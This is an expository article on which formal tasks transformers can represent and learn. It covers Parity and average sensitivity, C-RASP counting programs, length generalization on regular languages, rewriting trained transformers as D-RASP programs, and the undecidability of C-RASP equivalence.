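Parity needs only two states, yet transformers have trouble learning it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks, including eight-bit Parity. With 65,536 training examples of eight-bit Parity, the models got only 50% to 59% of a sample of those examples right. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the models did not even memorize their parities.

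Some transformers can compute Parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a construction with four layers and proves that one layer is not enough. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl|\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. In Parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. In Majority, a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, so the average sensitivity grows as $\sqrt{n}$. For 101 bits, the values are 101 for Parity and about 8 for Majority. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so one layer can't compute Parity on long strings.

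Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explain in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) why training also fails with more layers. They prove that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights ruin its answers, so training is unlikely to find it. In their experiments, the loss landscape became steeper for Parity as the inputs grew longer, but hardly changed for Majority.

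*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without considering training. A transformer with random weights almost surely fails at Parity once the inputs are long enough, because for some strings, flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that the loss minimum is far less steep when the model can write out intermediate steps, which makes the problem much smaller.

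One of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared comes close to equating small automata with easy tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how much information must pass from the first part of a text to the rest. By this measure every regular language is easy, because the first part only has to pass on the state of a DFA, so the theory predicts that Parity is easy and Majority is hard. In the experiments, small transformers had difficulty with Parity, while Majority was easy for them.

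### Programs that count

Programs modelled on attention can be better than automata at predicting what transformers learn. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted DFAs from recurrent networks, introduced the programming language RASP in 2021. Its "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" combines the values at those positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

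C-RASP is a variant of RASP in which information can move between positions only by counting how many positions, up to and including the current one, satisfy a condition. An attention head that attends equally to all of these positions can output the fraction that satisfy the condition. Two fractions over the same positions have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts.

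A short C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets of any depth, which no DFA can do. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this program, and the table shows each line with its values on the string `())(`.

| Line of the program | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
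| Violation: more closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept: no violations and equal numbers | no | yes | no | no |

The string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because of the earlier violation. To limit the depth to four, the programmer adds the condition that opening brackets never outnumber closing brackets by more than four. Raising the limit to 400 changes one number in the program, whereas the smallest DFA grows from 6 to 402 states.

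C-RASP has no operation for looking up a particular token. Altabaa and colleagues prove that it can't express the induction head's task, even for a fixed vocabulary. They also construct lookup tasks that one softmax head of width proportional to $m$ can solve, but that require a C-RASP program of size at least about $2^m/m$. For $m = 20$, that is around 52,000, up to a constant factor. The program is so large because it has to prepare an answer for every possible lookup in advance.

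Their small transformers learned the induction task anyway. With 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, a model trained on inputs up to length 32 still worked at length 256. C-RASP nevertheless predicted outcomes best of the seven theories, correctly for 16 of 19 tasks at the training lengths and 13 of 16 on longer inputs. These results don't carry over directly to large language models. The five pretrained models in the study, tested without written reasoning, failed at Majority on 128 symbols, a task that small transformers learn easily.

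### Regular languages on longer inputs

A researcher who extracts a DFA from short strings will want to know whether the model still follows it on long ones. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this, a procedure that decides whether any C-RASP program recognises a given regular language. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the syntactic monoid, the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the states of the smallest DFA. Parity has two such effects, keeping the state and switching it. But a DFA with $n$ states can have up to $n^n$ effects, so the procedure may be slow even for a small DFA.

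GPT-2-style models were trained on 125 regular languages to give the DFA's state after each symbol. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. Models for languages in C-RASP stayed almost perfectly accurate at ten times the training length. Models for other languages usually failed soon after length 50, and ten times as much training data did not help.

C-RASP can't express parity. It also can't express another two-state language, which contains the strings whose last a or b is a b, with any number of filler symbols allowed. A counting program can't express this rule because totals don't show whether an a or a b came last. Sensitivity doesn't explain this second case, because changing an early symbol almost never affects the answer.

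The same obstacle can occur in a language without being obvious from its DFA. Yang, Veseli and colleagues compare (ab + bbaa)\* and (ab + aabb)\*, whose strings are sequences of the two blocks in parentheses. The DFAs look alike, but transformers generalise to longer strings only on the first language, because the second contains the obstacle. From the states reached after a and after aab, reading ba always leads to the first of these states, and reading baab always leads to the second. The model therefore has to track whether ba or baab came last. In the first language, no symbol leads from two different states to the same live state, so this conflict can't arise.

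The test applies to models without position information. Yang, Veseli and colleagues removed the position encodings and put a separator after each symbol, so that a model couldn't simply look at the last few symbols. A head that can find the previous position has an easier task, which may be why Altabaa and colleagues' induction models succeeded only with some encodings.

Training can also fail on a language that is in C-RASP. Brackets of depth four are in C-RASP, but Altabaa and colleagues' models did not generalise on them from length 32 to length 256. Yang, Veseli and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 random initialisations per language and kept only runs that were perfect at the training lengths, so their results show which rules can generalise, not how often an ordinary training run finds them. For an extracted DFA, it is therefore more useful to learn that its language is not in C-RASP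 than that it is, because the match then probably won't last on longer strings.

### Rewriting trained transformers as programs

A trained model may not use a short program even if one exists for its task. To show what trained transformers do, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues rewrite them as programs and simplify them. The programs are in D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention. Each route that information can take through the attention heads becomes a separate variable, labelled by tokens or positions where possible. A model with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

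The method removes most of these lines by giving every connection an adjustable gate. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the predictions close to the model's. The simple replacements for the remaining matrices include "same token" and "one position back". For the task of finding the most frequent of 26 letters, the program shrank to three lines, which average the letters seen so far and predict the one with the largest share. A DFA that stored the exact count of each letter in a 50-letter input would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ states.

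The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is a two-step induction head. One head marks each position with the token before it. Another finds the position marked with the current token and copies the token there. For sorting numbers from a set of 150, the program finds the smallest number larger than the current one. A DFA would need a separate state for each set of numbers that could have occurred, and there are about $10^{45}$ such sets.

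The program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how attention can count. Uniform attention gives each symbol's share of the text, and the share of the single marker at the beginning serves as the unit. In a text of 99 brackets and one marker, the marker's share is 1%, so another opening bracket is allowed only if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than 4 percentage points. In longer texts, the unit is smaller, so the model has to detect smaller differences.

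The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some model generalised to longer inputs, and failed on the other three, which were Parity, addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. Of 17 regular languages, 14 had a model that generalised, and the method succeeded on nine of them. For the other five, it could not make the model's normalisation linear without changing the predictions. Each of these five languages can be recognised by a DFA with at most five states, so the method can fail to find a short program for a model even when the rule the model follows has a small automaton.

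High accuracy at the training lengths is not enough for the method to work either. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect at those lengths but failed on longer inputs. They tried to match each model only at the lengths where it was accurate, and succeeded with three. The method failed on one checkpoint of the copying model that was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths, but it worked on the fully trained model.

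So far the evidence comes from small models, each trained on one task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think that a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program, but that some of its parts might.

### Checking programs that count

If two DFAs with $n$ states each are not equivalent, they differ on some string of fewer than $2n$ symbols, so their equivalence can be checked by testing finitely many strings. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that C-RASP has no such computable limit. No procedure can decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts at least one string, even if the program counts only to depth two, as the bracket program does. Equivalence is therefore undecidable too, because a procedure for deciding it could compare any program with one that rejects everything.

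The proof turns equations into a program that accepts a string exactly when the string's symbol counts solve the equations. Each symbol's count is the value of a variable, and the program checks sums and products by comparing counts. In the 1970s, mathematicians settled Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no procedure can decide whether such equations have a solution in whole numbers.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example $x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4$, which has the solution $x = 95{,}800$, $y = 217{,}519$, $z = 414{,}560$ and $w = 422{,}481$. The string for this solution must also contain the intermediate products, so it has more than $10^{22}$ symbols. A tester who tried every string of up to a million symbols would see the program reject them all and might wrongly conclude that it accepts nothing.

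Equivalence is easier to check for programs that compare counts with constants but can't subtract one count from another. These programs have the same expressive power as transformers that use fixed precision throughout. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that if two such programs differ, they differ on some string whose length is at most exponential in their size, and that for some pairs the shortest such string is that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives computable generalization bounds for fixed-precision transformers with several layers.

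*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the bound from exponential to polynomial by measuring the length of strings in compressed form, where a run of a thousand 1s is written as a single repeated symbol. Adriaensen and Maene's model failed on a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. That string is very short when compressed, so a test that searched through short compressed strings would reach it early.
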